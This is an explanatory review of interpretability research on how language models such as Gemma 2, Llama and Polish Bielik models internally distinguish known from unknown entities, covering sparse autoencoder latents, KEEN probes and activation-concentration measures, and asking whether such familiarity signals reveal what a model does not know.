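# How Language Models Internally Recognize Unknown Entities, and Whether That Signal Shows What a Model Does Not Know

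## How language models recall facts, and what it means not to know an entity

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and it learns many facts during that training. It has no list of those facts or of the entities they concern, where an entity is a named thing a question can be about, such as a person, city, film or song. But the activity inside a model differs between entities it has learned about and entities it has not. Any such difference is a familiarity signal. Researchers can read these signals from the model's internal vectors. By altering the signals, they can make the model decline a question it could have answered, or give a birthday for a person who never existed. Whether the signals also show what a model does not know is a harder question, and the answer depends on how models recall facts and on what "does not know" means.

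A language model asked "When was the player LeBron James born?" can do three things. It can give the correct answer, December 30, 1984. It can decline for lack of information, typically with a line such as "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information". In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call this a knowledge refusal, to distinguish it from declining a harmful request. Or it can state a false date as fluently as a true one, which is a hallucination. Only the last two are possible for Wilson Brown, the name they use for a player who does not exist, because no date is correct. Gemma 2, a family of models whose parameters Google has published, declined the question about Brown in its ordinary state but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened one internal direction.

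### From a name to a fact

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The cuts can be arbitrary. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", an example from Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. None of those pieces has anything to do with north or east. Each token gets a vector, and a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance) updates that vector by adding to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token i at layer ℓ as

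x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

The running sum x is the residual stream. The term a comes from the attention heads, the only components that move information between token positions. They can use only the current token and earlier ones. The term m comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which transforms the vector at each position independently.

Information about an entity tends to gather on the last token of its name, because attention at each position can't draw on later tokens. At "Space", for example, the next word could still be "Needle", "Jam" or "Station". Feucht and colleagues found signs of this when they trained simple classifiers to recover nearby tokens from a position's vector. On the last token of a name, the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers. They interpret this as the model overwriting the fragments of the name with a representation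 of the whole entity. They tested only known entities and leave open what happens with a plausible-sounding fictional town.

The idea that MLP sublayers hold facts took shape in 2020, when Mor Geva and three co-authors pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that an MLP sublayer has almost the same form as a lookup memory. The sublayer compares the incoming vector x with each stored key to compute the coefficients f(x·Kᵀ), then adds up the stored values, weighted by those coefficients. Geva et al. conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours tokens likely to follow it.

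Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, then went looking for the place where recall happens. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and yields "Seattle". In the second, noise on the subject's token vectors damages the prediction. The third repeats the noisy run but puts back a single internal vector from the clean one. The gain in the probability P of the correct answer o is the indirect effect of that vector:

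IE = P(o, noisy run with one clean vector) − P(o, noisy run)

Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6.

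In 2023, Geva and colleagues traced the order of the steps by which GPT-2 and GPT-J recall a fact. When they blocked the final position, where the answer appears, from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation (as in "is owned by"), lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the effect came at earlier layers. To see what the subject's last token contained, they converted its vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and compared the top 50 with Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". In the upper layers of both models, close to half of the 50 matched. Zeroing the early MLP sublayers cut that share by about 88% in GPT-2, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. Attention then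 extracted the answer. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention update to the final position had the eventual answer as its top token. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own list, so the heads were selecting one attribute from many.

On this account, when a model is asked for LeBron James's birth date, early layers gather the pieces of his name on the last token of his name. MLP sublayers in the early and middle layers add attributes such as basketball, his teams and a birth date. The rest of the question marks the final position as one where a date should follow, and later attention heads carry the birth date there. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar pathway in two sizes of Gemma 2, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the general outline as canonical.

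The details of this account have less support. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They confirmed the role of early MLP sublayers in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention mattered more in Qwen-based models. The Qwen result is tentative because it rests on 100 facts per model and one of their interventions did not show it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used 2,000 prompts per model in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They could freeze the entity's vector after about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B, and after layer 8 in Qwen3 8B, and on average still get the correct answer. But each fact needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and in about 80% of cases a second, deeper set of layers could also retrieve the fact. They call the view that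 facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", though they cannot tell whether the deeper sets contribute when the model runs normally.

One of Hochman and colleagues' side results concerns familiarity. They looked for a point on each route where they could decode the entity's full name from its vector, and found one on only 12.9% of Llama's main routes and 9.1% of Qwen's. Their decoding method may miss some cases, but a model can apparently recall a fact about someone without passing through any state that researchers can identify as recognition of that person.

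Geva and colleagues, Choe and colleagues, and Hochman and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Their results therefore describe only successful recall, and their data don't cover a question about Wilson Brown.

### Reading and changing the vectors

A residual-stream vector typically has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites such a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ferrando and colleagues use this form:

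a(x) = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

SAE(x) = a(x)·W_dec + b_dec

Here a(x) is a long list of activations, one for each dictionary entry, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. The rows of W_dec are the directions, and the two b terms are constant offsets. A dictionary entry, with its activation and its direction, is a latent. Training minimises

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

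The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term is λ times the number of active latents, so it penalises using many at once. Training doesn't specify what each latent should respond to, so researchers work that out afterwards. Some are known-entity latents, which fire mostly on entities the model has facts about, and others are unknown-entity latents, which fire mostly on entities it has no facts about.

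With a probe the researcher picks the property first, collects labelled examples, and trains a simple classifier to read the property from the model's vectors. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, use

f(z) = σ(θ·z)

where z summarises the model's vectors on the last token of a name, θ is a learned set of weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They train f to predict the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly.

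A probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Steering tests for such a part. The researcher adds a direction d to the residual stream while the model runs, scaled by a number α:

x_new = x + α·d

If d is the direction of an SAE latent, this amounts to raising that latent's activation by α, or lowering it if α is negative. A change in the output is evidence that the direction matters, as long as adding random directions at similar strength does not produce the same change.

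Researchers often evaluate a signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a familiarity score gives two known players 0.9 and 0.4, and two invented players 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a known player with an invented one, and the known player scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so even a high value does not determine the score above which a name should count as known.

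It also matters whether the measurements come from a base model or a chat model. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A base model tends to continue a sentence about Wilson Brown's birth with something that looks like a date. Developers train chat models not to do this. Gemma 2's developers, for example, report that they included data encouraging refusals to reduce hallucinations.

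### Three meanings of "does not know"

When someone says that a model does not know an entity, they may mean that the name is unfamiliar, that the model holds no facts about the entity, or that it lacks the one fact asked for. In practice, these do not always occur together.

A model may know facts about a person even when the name it is given looks unfamiliar. The strongest unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", but a model might well recognize the typo and answer questions about the famous athlete Michael Jordan. A model could also come to treat a name's tokens as a familiar unit while knowing nothing about the person, for example if the name appeared in hundreds of lists of signatories but never with any information about them.

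The most common case is probably a single missing fact about an entity the model otherwise knows. Gottesman and Geva asked Pythia 12B, an open model, 12 questions about George Washington, and it answered two thirds of them correctly. The model seems to know who Washington was, but it may not know the answers to the other questions.

Wrong answers alone don't show which of these states a model is in. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded everything in between. They acknowledge that a model may correctly guess an attribute of an entity it knows nothing about, or miss the chosen attributes of one it does know. Mislabelling some names matters little when the aim is to find features that separate two large groups, but it matters much more for a claim about one name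 and one fact. Gottesman and Geva's graded measure helps, since a score of zero over many questions suggests that the model knows no facts about the entity, while a middling score suggests that it knows only some. However, their question sets average only 5.3 questions per entity, so a score of zero is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems.

### Elicitation experiments and their negative cases

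A model may also refuse or answer wrongly when it has the fact but fails to produce it. Elicitation experiments test whether a method, such as a new prompt, further training or steering, gets a model to reveal what it knows. Scoring these experiments requires labels for what the model knows, obtained independently of the method being tested.

Some of the labels must be negative, marking questions whose answers the model does not hold. Suppose an experimenter has 50 questions about real players whose birth dates the model holds but declines to give. One method makes the model give all 50 dates. Another stops the model from ever refusing, which also produces all 50. The methods look the same until the experimenter adds 50 questions about invented players, which the model still declines under the first method but answers with made-up dates under the second. This difference matters when someone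 applies the methods to questions whose answers they cannot check, which is where elicitation would be most useful. Merely counting how many refusals disappear would be even more misleading, because the steering that made Gemma 2 invent an answer about Wilson Brown would count as a success.

The experimenter must be sure that the model lacks the answers to these negative questions. A question the model has failed before is a poor choice, because the new method may draw out a fact the model had stored, and the experimenter would then count a correct answer as a fabrication. Invented names avoid this problem, since there is no birth date for the model to have stored (real people who became known after the training data ends are another option). But invented names do not help with an obscure real person about whom the model might have learned a little. In that case, the experimenter wants a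 way to establish that the fact is absent without relying on the model's answers. Researchers could use a familiarity signal, which they can read from the name alone, but it measures whether the name is familiar, and the negative label has to be about whether the birth date is stored.

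## Finding internal features that separate known from unknown entities

To find the known-entity and unknown-entity latents, Ferrando and colleagues sorted real entities into those Gemma 2 could answer questions about and those it could not. They then ran the model on both groups and searched sparse autoencoder dictionaries for latents that activated on only one group. They released the paper in November 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The result depends heavily on how they sorted the entities, because a latent that separates the two groups is only as reliable a sign of missing knowledge as the "unknown" label.

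### Sorting entities by the model's answers

The entities come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in structured form. The authors collected four types, with a few attributes for each:

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Films | cast, director, screenwriter, genre, running time, release date | 10,895 |
| Songs | album, artist, genre, year of publication | 8,448 |
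| Cities | coordinates, elevation, population, country | 7,904 |
| Basketball players | teams, birth date, birthplace | 7,487 |

They turned these facts into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters) complete them. They then checked each completion against Wikidata using fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling.

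Ferrando's team labeled an entity known if the model gave at least two right answers about it and unknown if it gave none, and they discarded the rest. Appendix A of their paper gives a threshold of 1, which almost certainly means that an entity needed more than one right answer, since if one had been enough, there would have been nothing to discard. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026), which re-examined the latents using the labels that Ferrando's team released, also gives the rule as two or more.

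The authors acknowledge that some labels will be wrong. Lucky guesses are one cause, since a model can often guess a city's country from the look of its name. Requiring two correct answers for a "known" label helps, because an unknown entity with only one lucky guess is discarded. But a film has six attributes and a player only three, so the model has more chances to guess two correctly for a film it knows nothing about.

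If such errors are random, they make a latent look worse than it is. Suppose that a share e₁ of the "known" group is really unknown, and a share e₂ of the "unknown" group is really known. As long as the errors have nothing to do with whether the latent fires, the difference in firing rates between the groups shrinks by a fixed factor:

measured difference = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true difference

If 5% of the entities in one group and 10% in the other are mislabeled, a latent that separated known from unknown perfectly would still show a difference of 0.85 between the groups. The rough division that the paper reports using was therefore reasonable. This calculation fails when the errors depend on the names themselves. For example, if the model guesses well on German-looking city names, some of those cities enter the known group because of their spelling, and a latent that responds to German spelling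 will seem to track knowledge.

The entities in the unknown group are real. One example is Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B. The chat version of the model gives his birthplace as Berlin. Some of these names may well have appeared in the model's training data. "Unknown" here means that the model failed a handful of questions about the entity, and a model that had learned only Barnhorst's playing position would fail them too.

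Discarding the entities in the middle also removed the hardest cases, so the scores measure only how well a latent separates entities the model knows fairly well from entities on which it fails completely. They don't measure how the latent responds to a player whose team the model knows but whose birth date it doesn't, a case that would often come up in an elicitation experiment.

### Scoring and choosing the latents

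The researchers used 50% of the entities to find latents, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each entity's name, where information about the entity tends to gather. They then converted those vectors into latent activations using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that covers every layer of Gemma 2.

For each latent, let f_known be the share of known-entity prompts on which its activation is above zero, and f_unknown the same share for unknown-entity prompts. The separation scores are

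s_known = f_known − f_unknown

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

To take invented figures, a latent that fires on 90% of known entities and 15% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.75. A latent that fires on every name scores zero, and so does one that never fires. A faint activation counts as much as a strong one, because the score registers only whether the latent fired. For a signal that is simply on or off, the score also converts directly into an AUROC. If ties count as half,

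AUROC = (1 + s) / 2

so a separation score of 0.75 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.875.

A latent could earn a good score on the pooled entities by doing very well on just one type. A latent for famous basketball players would separate the players and have nothing to do with songs. The authors wanted something more general, so they computed the score separately for each entity type t and ranked latents by their worst result:

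known-entity latent = the latent, over all layers, with the highest value of min_t s_known(t)

They chose the unknown-entity latent in the same way, using the unknown scores. Suppose latent A scores 0.85 on players and 0.50 on songs, while latent B scores 0.60 and 0.62. A has the higher average (0.675 against 0.61), but they would choose B because its lowest score is higher (0.60 against 0.50).

The separation score also doesn't measure whether a latent fires outside entity names. If famous names contain more common words than obscure ones, a latent that fires on common words anywhere in a text could separate the two groups without being specific to entities. To exclude such latents, the researchers sampled random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and dropped every latent that fired on more than 2% of them. The last tokens of names should be a small part of ordinary text,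 so a latent specific to them should pass. A latent specific to oddly spelled names would also pass, so the filter cannot establish that a latent responds to knowledge.

The Gemma Scope dictionaries have more than 15,000 latents per layer, and Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the search covered hundreds of thousands of candidates. With so many candidates, the best one will usually perform slightly better on the entities used to choose it than on new ones. The worst-case rule limits this problem because a latent would have to score well by chance on all four entity types at once. Still, the fairest figures come from entities that weren't used to choose the latent.

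### What the search found

Some latents fired almost exclusively on known entities, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues plotted the five best latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. They also took each latent's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. The highest of these scores tended to rise towards the middle layers, so the latents that work for all four types are concentrated there too. Latents in earlier layers were weaker and more specialised. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

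This profile fits the account of recall in which early and middle layers add attributes to an entity's last token, since a latent could hardly reflect the available facts before the model starts retrieving them. But early layers also assemble the name from its tokens, so a latent that responds only to a familiar string of tokens, and not to facts about the entity, could appear at about the same depth.

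The two latents that won the search in Gemma 2 2B sit somewhat above the peak. Che and Li identify them as latent 7957 at layer 13, for known entities, and latent 11898 at layer 15, for unknown ones. (Anyone looking them up should be careful with the layer numbers, because the vectors that the paper counts as the input to layer 15 appear in the Gemma Scope release as the output of layer 14.)

Changing one word of a name can change which latent fires. The known-entity latent fires on the film "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent fires on "20 Angry Men", which does not exist. The same happens with the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" and an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

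The paper checks whether the latents extend beyond the four entity types used in the search by running them on 40 sentences written by a language model. Half of the sentences mention real things, such as Walmart, the Mona Lisa and the theory of evolution, and the other half mention inventions such as Quixium alloy and the bazaars of Khalindor. The paper takes the activations as a sign that the latents are highly general. But the sentences are more of a demonstration than a test, because the paper gives no firing rates for them and most of the invented names look invented. The fantasy half also includes the Philosopher's Stone and the Vorpal Blade, which probably appear many times in any large model's training data. Results on songs released after the models' training data ends also suggest that the latents are general.

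Che and Li tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 800 entities from the published test split, which were held out from the search. The average AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. If the latents were simply on or off, those values would correspond to separation scores of about 0.75 and 0.49. The known-entity result is strong for one latent out of hundreds of thousands. The unknown-entity result is much weaker, with the latent putting a known and an unknown entity in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

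The unknown-entity latent misses some unknown entities altogether. On 400 questions about such entities, Che and Li measured the latent's raw score, before JumpReLU sets low values to zero. The median was 4.8, but the scores ranged from −8.0 to 31.7, and a latent with a negative raw score cannot fire. The latent's failure to fire is therefore poor evidence that the model knows an entity, even if its firing is fairly good evidence that the model does not.

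Ferrando and colleagues repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope sparse autoencoders. They started again with the same scores and the same rule rather than looking for counterparts of the Gemma latents. The best and most general latents were again in the intermediate layers. Che and Li report that the top unknown-entity latent is at layer 15 of this 32-layer model. Ferrando and colleagues find the agreement reassuring because the models and their autoencoders differ considerably in design. The agreement also makes it unlikely that the latents are specific to Gemma Scope.

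On text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, the two latents in Gemma 2 2B fired on 0.6% and 0.5% of tokens. Llama's known-entity latent fired on 0.2%, but its unknown-entity latent fired on 2.6%. That is above the 2% limit, although the limit was applied to a different collection of text. A latent that fires this often presumably also responds to things other than the names of unknown entities.

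### When the signal is learned

The Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, using text like the model's own training data, and the search for latents also used the base model. The distinction between known and unknown entities must therefore exist before the model is trained to hold a conversation or to refuse when it doesn't know the answer.

A model trained only to predict text may learn to separate known from unknown entities because the distinction helps it predict what comes next. A famous player's name is likely to be followed by a particular team or city, but after an unfamiliar name the model can do no better than predict something generic about players. This explanation is speculative, and because the experiments used only finished models, they don't show when in pretraining the latents appear.

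The distinction between known and unknown entities survives chat training. Che and Li took both the latents and the labels from the base model but measured their AUROCs in the chat model, where the known-entity latent still separated the groups well. Ferrando's team found that steering with these latents changes how often the chat model declines to answer, and they suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

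Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, offer limited further evidence that these features originate in pretraining. In Gemma 2 2B, they measured the cosine between a direction for detecting fake entities and a direction for producing refusals, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.1197 before chat training and 0.1200 after it, and they conclude that pretraining establishes this geometry. But they built both directions from the model's output weights for hand-picked words such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot", so the match could simply mean that chat training barely changed those weights. It reveals little about how either version of the model responds to a name.

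In one abstract of the original paper, Ferrando and colleagues write that their findings suggest models "might have self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities, but in the abstract on the ICLR website they write that the findings show models "can have self-knowledge". The cautious version fits the search results better. The search found activity that differs between names the model can answer questions about and names it can't, but the two groups probably also differ in how famous the entities are and how often their names appear in text. A latent could track any of these differences. Ferrando and colleagues also note that this kind of awareness may be specific to factual recall and need not imply other forms of self-knowledge.

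### Later replications

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026 workshop) reports the replication on the newest model, Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model roughly three times the size of the largest one in the original study. Vicentino used a different kind of autoencoder, Top-K, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active at once. The best single latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities across types with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898). The signal was again strongest in the middle of the model.

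Vicentino also trained an ordinary probe on layer 32, which reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941), and reports that the latent and the probe are statistically indistinguishable. With intervals this wide, the test could easily have missed a real advantage for the probe. The replication supports the claim that a general signal exists and peaks in the middle layers, but it gives no reason to think that a single latent is the best way to read that signal.

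Che and Li cite a 2026 study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, which found that autoencoders, especially Top-K ones, can learn different features from the same data when they start from different random values. A latent such as number 11898 belongs to one particular dictionary, so a replication that trains a new dictionary may not find the same latent, but it can find one that does the same job.

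A single model can have several candidate latents for unknown entities. Galeone and colleagues report that a different Gemma Scope latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, number 15356 at layer 22, fired on 88% of fake entities and no real ones. That would be a separation score of 0.88, far above what Che and Li's AUROC implies for the original unknown-entity latent. But Galeone and colleagues used a much easier test, with 50 questions about plainly invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. Nobody has shown that latent 15356 would do as well on obscure but real players and songs.

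*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reuses the search for unlearning, which means making a model lose selected knowledge. It makes a similar change to the unknown group, which consists of synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez", while the known group includes names like Harry Potter. The model can't have stored facts about synthetic names, but the chosen latents may respond to something peculiar to made-up names. This work is better evidence that the method is convenient than that the original latents measure knowledge.

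In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder used sparse projections to extract directions associated with inventing facts about unknown entities. Their result is about what a model does after an unfamiliar name appears, so it complements the original finding but does not replicate it.

The signal does not depend on sparse autoencoders either. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a test on Bielik, a family of Polish models, that used the dispersion of a model's activations, which can be computed without labels. For athletes, at least one measure of dispersion separated known names from fabricated ones in every model, with AUROCs from 0.946 to 0.984. The same detector also worked in three other domains. These results are not fairly comparable with the much lower AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.874 that Che and Li found for the Gemma latents, because the models and measures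 differ, and because the Bielik test used fabricated names while the Gemma test used real entities that the model failed to answer questions about. Galeone's latent also got its high score (88% and 0%) on a test with invented names. A familiarity signal may be much better at detecting an invented player than a real one about whom the model has learned almost nothing.

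## How familiarity is read from hidden states, and what it tracks

A single SAE latent is one of several ways to read familiarity from a model's vectors. Researchers can also train a probe on the vector at an entity's name or at the end of the question, or measure how concentrated a layer's activity is. These other methods have produced most of the evidence on whether the signal comes in degrees and whether it predicts correct answers.

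### The KEEN probe

Work on probes for entity knowledge largely starts from KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), which Gottesman and Geva published in 2024. It predicts y(s), the share of questions about an entity s that the model answers correctly. To get the probe's input, they placed each name in the neutral sentence "This document describes [name]" and took the vectors on its last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled each entry to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the three vectors into one, z(s). Training then chose the weights θ that minimise the squared error

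(y(s) − σ(θ·z(s)))²

over the training entities. The 3,472 entities came from PopQA, a public question set. The test set held 20% of them, and none of these appeared in training.

Across six models, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the test entities ranged from 0.58 to 0.68, so the probe accounts for between a third and just under half of the variation (the square of the correlation). Some of the rest is probably noise in the measured accuracy, since each entity has only about five questions and one lucky guess raises its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Gottesman and Geva also trained KEEN to predict the share of correct claims in biographies that the models wrote, and the correlations were 0.66 to 0.77.

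Popularity was a much worse predictor, with views of an entity's Wikipedia page correlating with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. But this baseline used raw view counts, which a few hugely popular pages dominate. The logarithm of the view counts nearly matched KEEN on Vicuna 13B's biographies, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.66, though KEEN's lead was larger in the other cases.

In an experiment that bears directly on elicitation, Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. The model's accuracy on these entities rose by 0.16 on average and their KEEN scores by 0.18, although the probe had not changed. Accuracy on other entities fell, while their KEEN scores barely moved. Gottesman and Geva selected 85 of these other entities, on which accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while KEEN scores went from 0.46 to 0.49. They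 then copied the vectors for each name from a middle layer of the further-trained model into its second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later layers. Accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level on average.

The facts were therefore still in the model, but its later layers had stopped producing them. For these entities, the probe was a better guide than the model's answers to what the model had stored. The researchers chose the 85 because their scores had not fallen, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

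KEEN is less helpful for entities the model knows little about, because it tends to overrate them. Entities on which the model's accuracy was between 0 and 0.5 generally scored between 0.1 and 0.5, so a low score doesn't establish that the model has stored nothing about an entity. The probe also gives only one number per entity. Gottesman and Geva note that it might predict that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but this score doesn't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

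### Reading the end of the question

A probe can instead read the last token of the question, after the model has processed both the name and the rest of the question. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* compares the two positions in Polish models. The last token of the name separated known from invented entities slightly better, but the main results use the last token of the question because a rare string of letters can alter the hidden states at its own tokens whether or not the model knows the entity.

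The vector read there also depends on how the question is worded. In the 7B model, a probe trained on "What is" questions about cities reached an AUROC of only 0.637 on "Who is" questions about athletes. When questions about cities and writers shared one neutral wording, probes trained on writers separated familiar from unfamiliar cities with an AUROC of at least 0.999 in all four models. Probes trained on cities still did less well on writers (0.82 to 0.98), so wording was only part of the problem.

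### Measures of concentration

The same study also used measures that need no trained classifier. The idea behind them is that retrieving a stored fact should strongly activate relatively few neurons, while making one up should spread the activity more widely. Here a neuron is one entry of the vector a inside an MLP sublayer. Each neuron's share of the total activity is

p_i = a_i² / Σ_j a_j²

and the two measures are the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy:

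IPR = Σ_i p_i²

S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Concentrated activity gives a high IPR and a low entropy. The value 1/IPR can be read as the effective number of active neurons. If four neurons each have 25% of the activity, the IPR is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the IPR is 0.52 and the effective number falls to about 1.9.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* still used labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two measures, which raises the AUROC of even a useless measure. When the whole selection was repeated with shuffled labels, 5% of trials gave AUROCs above 0.70, so 0.70 is a better benchmark here than 0.5. The reported values, 0.946 to 0.984 for athletes, are far above it. A supervised probe did slightly better, at 0.990 to 1.000.

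The result for any particular layer is sensitive to how activations are clipped. A few neurons in a language model can have enormous activations on almost any input, so the method first clips values above the 99th percentile. Clipping at the 95th percentile instead lowered the entropy's AUROC at layer 22 of the smallest model from 0.944 to 0.509, about chance, though another layer still reached 0.910. It is safer to choose the layer and clipping level again for each model.

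### Familiarity as a matter of degree

Separating famous athletes from invented ones is easy, and nearly perfect scores can't show whether familiarity comes in degrees. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, July 2026) introduces a harder dataset. The paper is a single-author preprint that was still under review, so its results need independent confirmation.

The dataset has 1,440 Polish names, with 300 real entities and 60 invented ones in each of four groups: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka sorted the real entities into ten equal bands by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages over 12 months. The invented names contain about as many tokens as the real ones. For each of twelve chat models, Brzezinka trained a probe at the end of the question to separate the three most popular bands from the invented names. The probe's score for an entity is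 the estimated probability that the entity is real.

If familiarity is graded, this score should rise with popularity among the real entities. The table gives the rank correlation between the score and page views, averaged over the four groups. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the entities by score gives exactly the same order as ranking them by page views, and 0 would mean no relation.

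| Model family | Main training | Models | Correlation with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Polish-centred | 4, from 1.5B to 11B | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | existing models trained further on Polish text | 3, from 4B to 12B | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 | multilingual | 2, about 4B and 12B | 0.09 for both |
| Qwen3 | multilingual | 3, from 1.7B to 14B | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3 14B showed a weaker relation than the 1.5B Bielik model. Scores from Gemma 4 and Qwen3 did differ between real and fictitious entities, but they hardly changed between the least and the most popular entities.

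Comparing the PLLuM models with the models they started from is more informative, because each pair shares an architecture, a tokenizer and a size. The correlation rose from 0.102 in Mistral NeMo to 0.277 in the 12B PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.193 in Llama 3.1 to 0.359 in the 8B PLLuM model. Brzezinka attributes the rise solely to continued pretraining on Polish text. That is the most likely explanation, but the PLLuM models also went through their own instruction tuning, which could have contributed.

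These results support the idea that the signal reflects how much a model's training data covered an entity. They are weaker evidence that Qwen3 and Gemma 4 have no graded signal. Polish page views may be a poor measure of what was in a multilingual model's training data, and the same models might show a clear gradient on American athletes. Brzezinka also acknowledges that part of the correlation in the Polish models comes from the probe's training, which used popular entities as the examples of real ones. Models in the same family share much of their training, so the effective sample is closer to four than twelve.

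The gap between the two ways of reading the signal is also larger with the wider range of entities. In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.859 to 0.934, compared with 0.657 to 0.746 for the measures of concentration. The spelling of the names may account for part of the probe's success. Measures of concentration take little compute and work well on famous names, but they are much less effective when the real entities include obscure ones.

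### Polish and English questions

A probe at the end of a Polish question might have learned something specific to Polish questions. To check, Brzezinka trained probes on questions in Polish or English and tested them on questions in the other language, swapping "Kim jest" and "Who is" but keeping the names unchanged. The experiment used four Bielik models, two Gemma 4 models, and the smaller dataset from the earlier Bielik study. The probes kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC in the other language.

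But the probes had already seen the same names in the other language. When Brzezinka tested them on entities they hadn't seen, the Bielik probes still kept 98 to 100%, while the Gemma 4 probes kept only 74 to 93%. These percentages flatter the probes, because even guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. If a probe scores 0.90 within one language, guessing in the other would "keep" 56% of it, and keeping 74% means an AUROC of about 0.67. So the signal survives a change of question language in Bielik, and the evidence for Gemma 4 is much weaker. (The preprint's discussion still lists the test on unseen entities as work to be done, an inconsistency that peer review might have caught.)

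English questions didn't strengthen the signal in Gemma 4 either. Its AUROCs were 0.001 to 0.034 lower than with Polish questions. This suggests that the model has trouble with the Polish entities themselves, since if the problem were understanding the questions, English should have helped.

### Familiarity and correct answers

A model can find an entity familiar and still get facts about it wrong. In the earlier Bielik study, the familiarity signal was close to perfect at every model size, but the models were much less reliable on facts about 42 famous athletes. From smallest to largest, they gave five fully correct answers out of five for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the athletes. Small models often identified the person correctly but added false achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Some answers failed because the length limit cut them off. A more lenient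 marking scheme raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33, which still increased with model size.

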